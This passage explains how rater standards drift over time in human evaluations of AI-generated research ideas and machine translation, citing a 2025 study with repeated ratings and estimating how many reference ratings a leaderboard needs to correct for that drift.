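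A reference set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real shift in scores from chance. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from –0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that individual ratings are noisy, because one person's score for the same idea had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently call it a real change of opinion.

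Between the waves, the team used the first ratings to tune its system for selecting AI ideas. The selected ideas seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared when the team subtracted the change in the unchanged idea's rating. This correction relied on a single reference idea per person, and its uncertainty was larger than the estimated drift, so the result doesn't rule out a small lasting improvement.

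Several hundred reference ratings would give a more precise correction. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the estimated drift has a standard error of 2.8 points with 100 independent ratings in each year and 1.3 points with 500. Collecting 500 ratings would take about ten hours for each language pair at the average speed of the ESA raters in the 2025 WMT contest.

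Leaderboard organizers may not want to correct for every change in standards. Readers who now expect a translation to be natural as well as accurate have a reason to mark down one that was acceptable in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing both the current ratings and a version corrected to a fixed standard. People need the current ratings to choose a translation system today and the corrected ones to measure progress since 2023.
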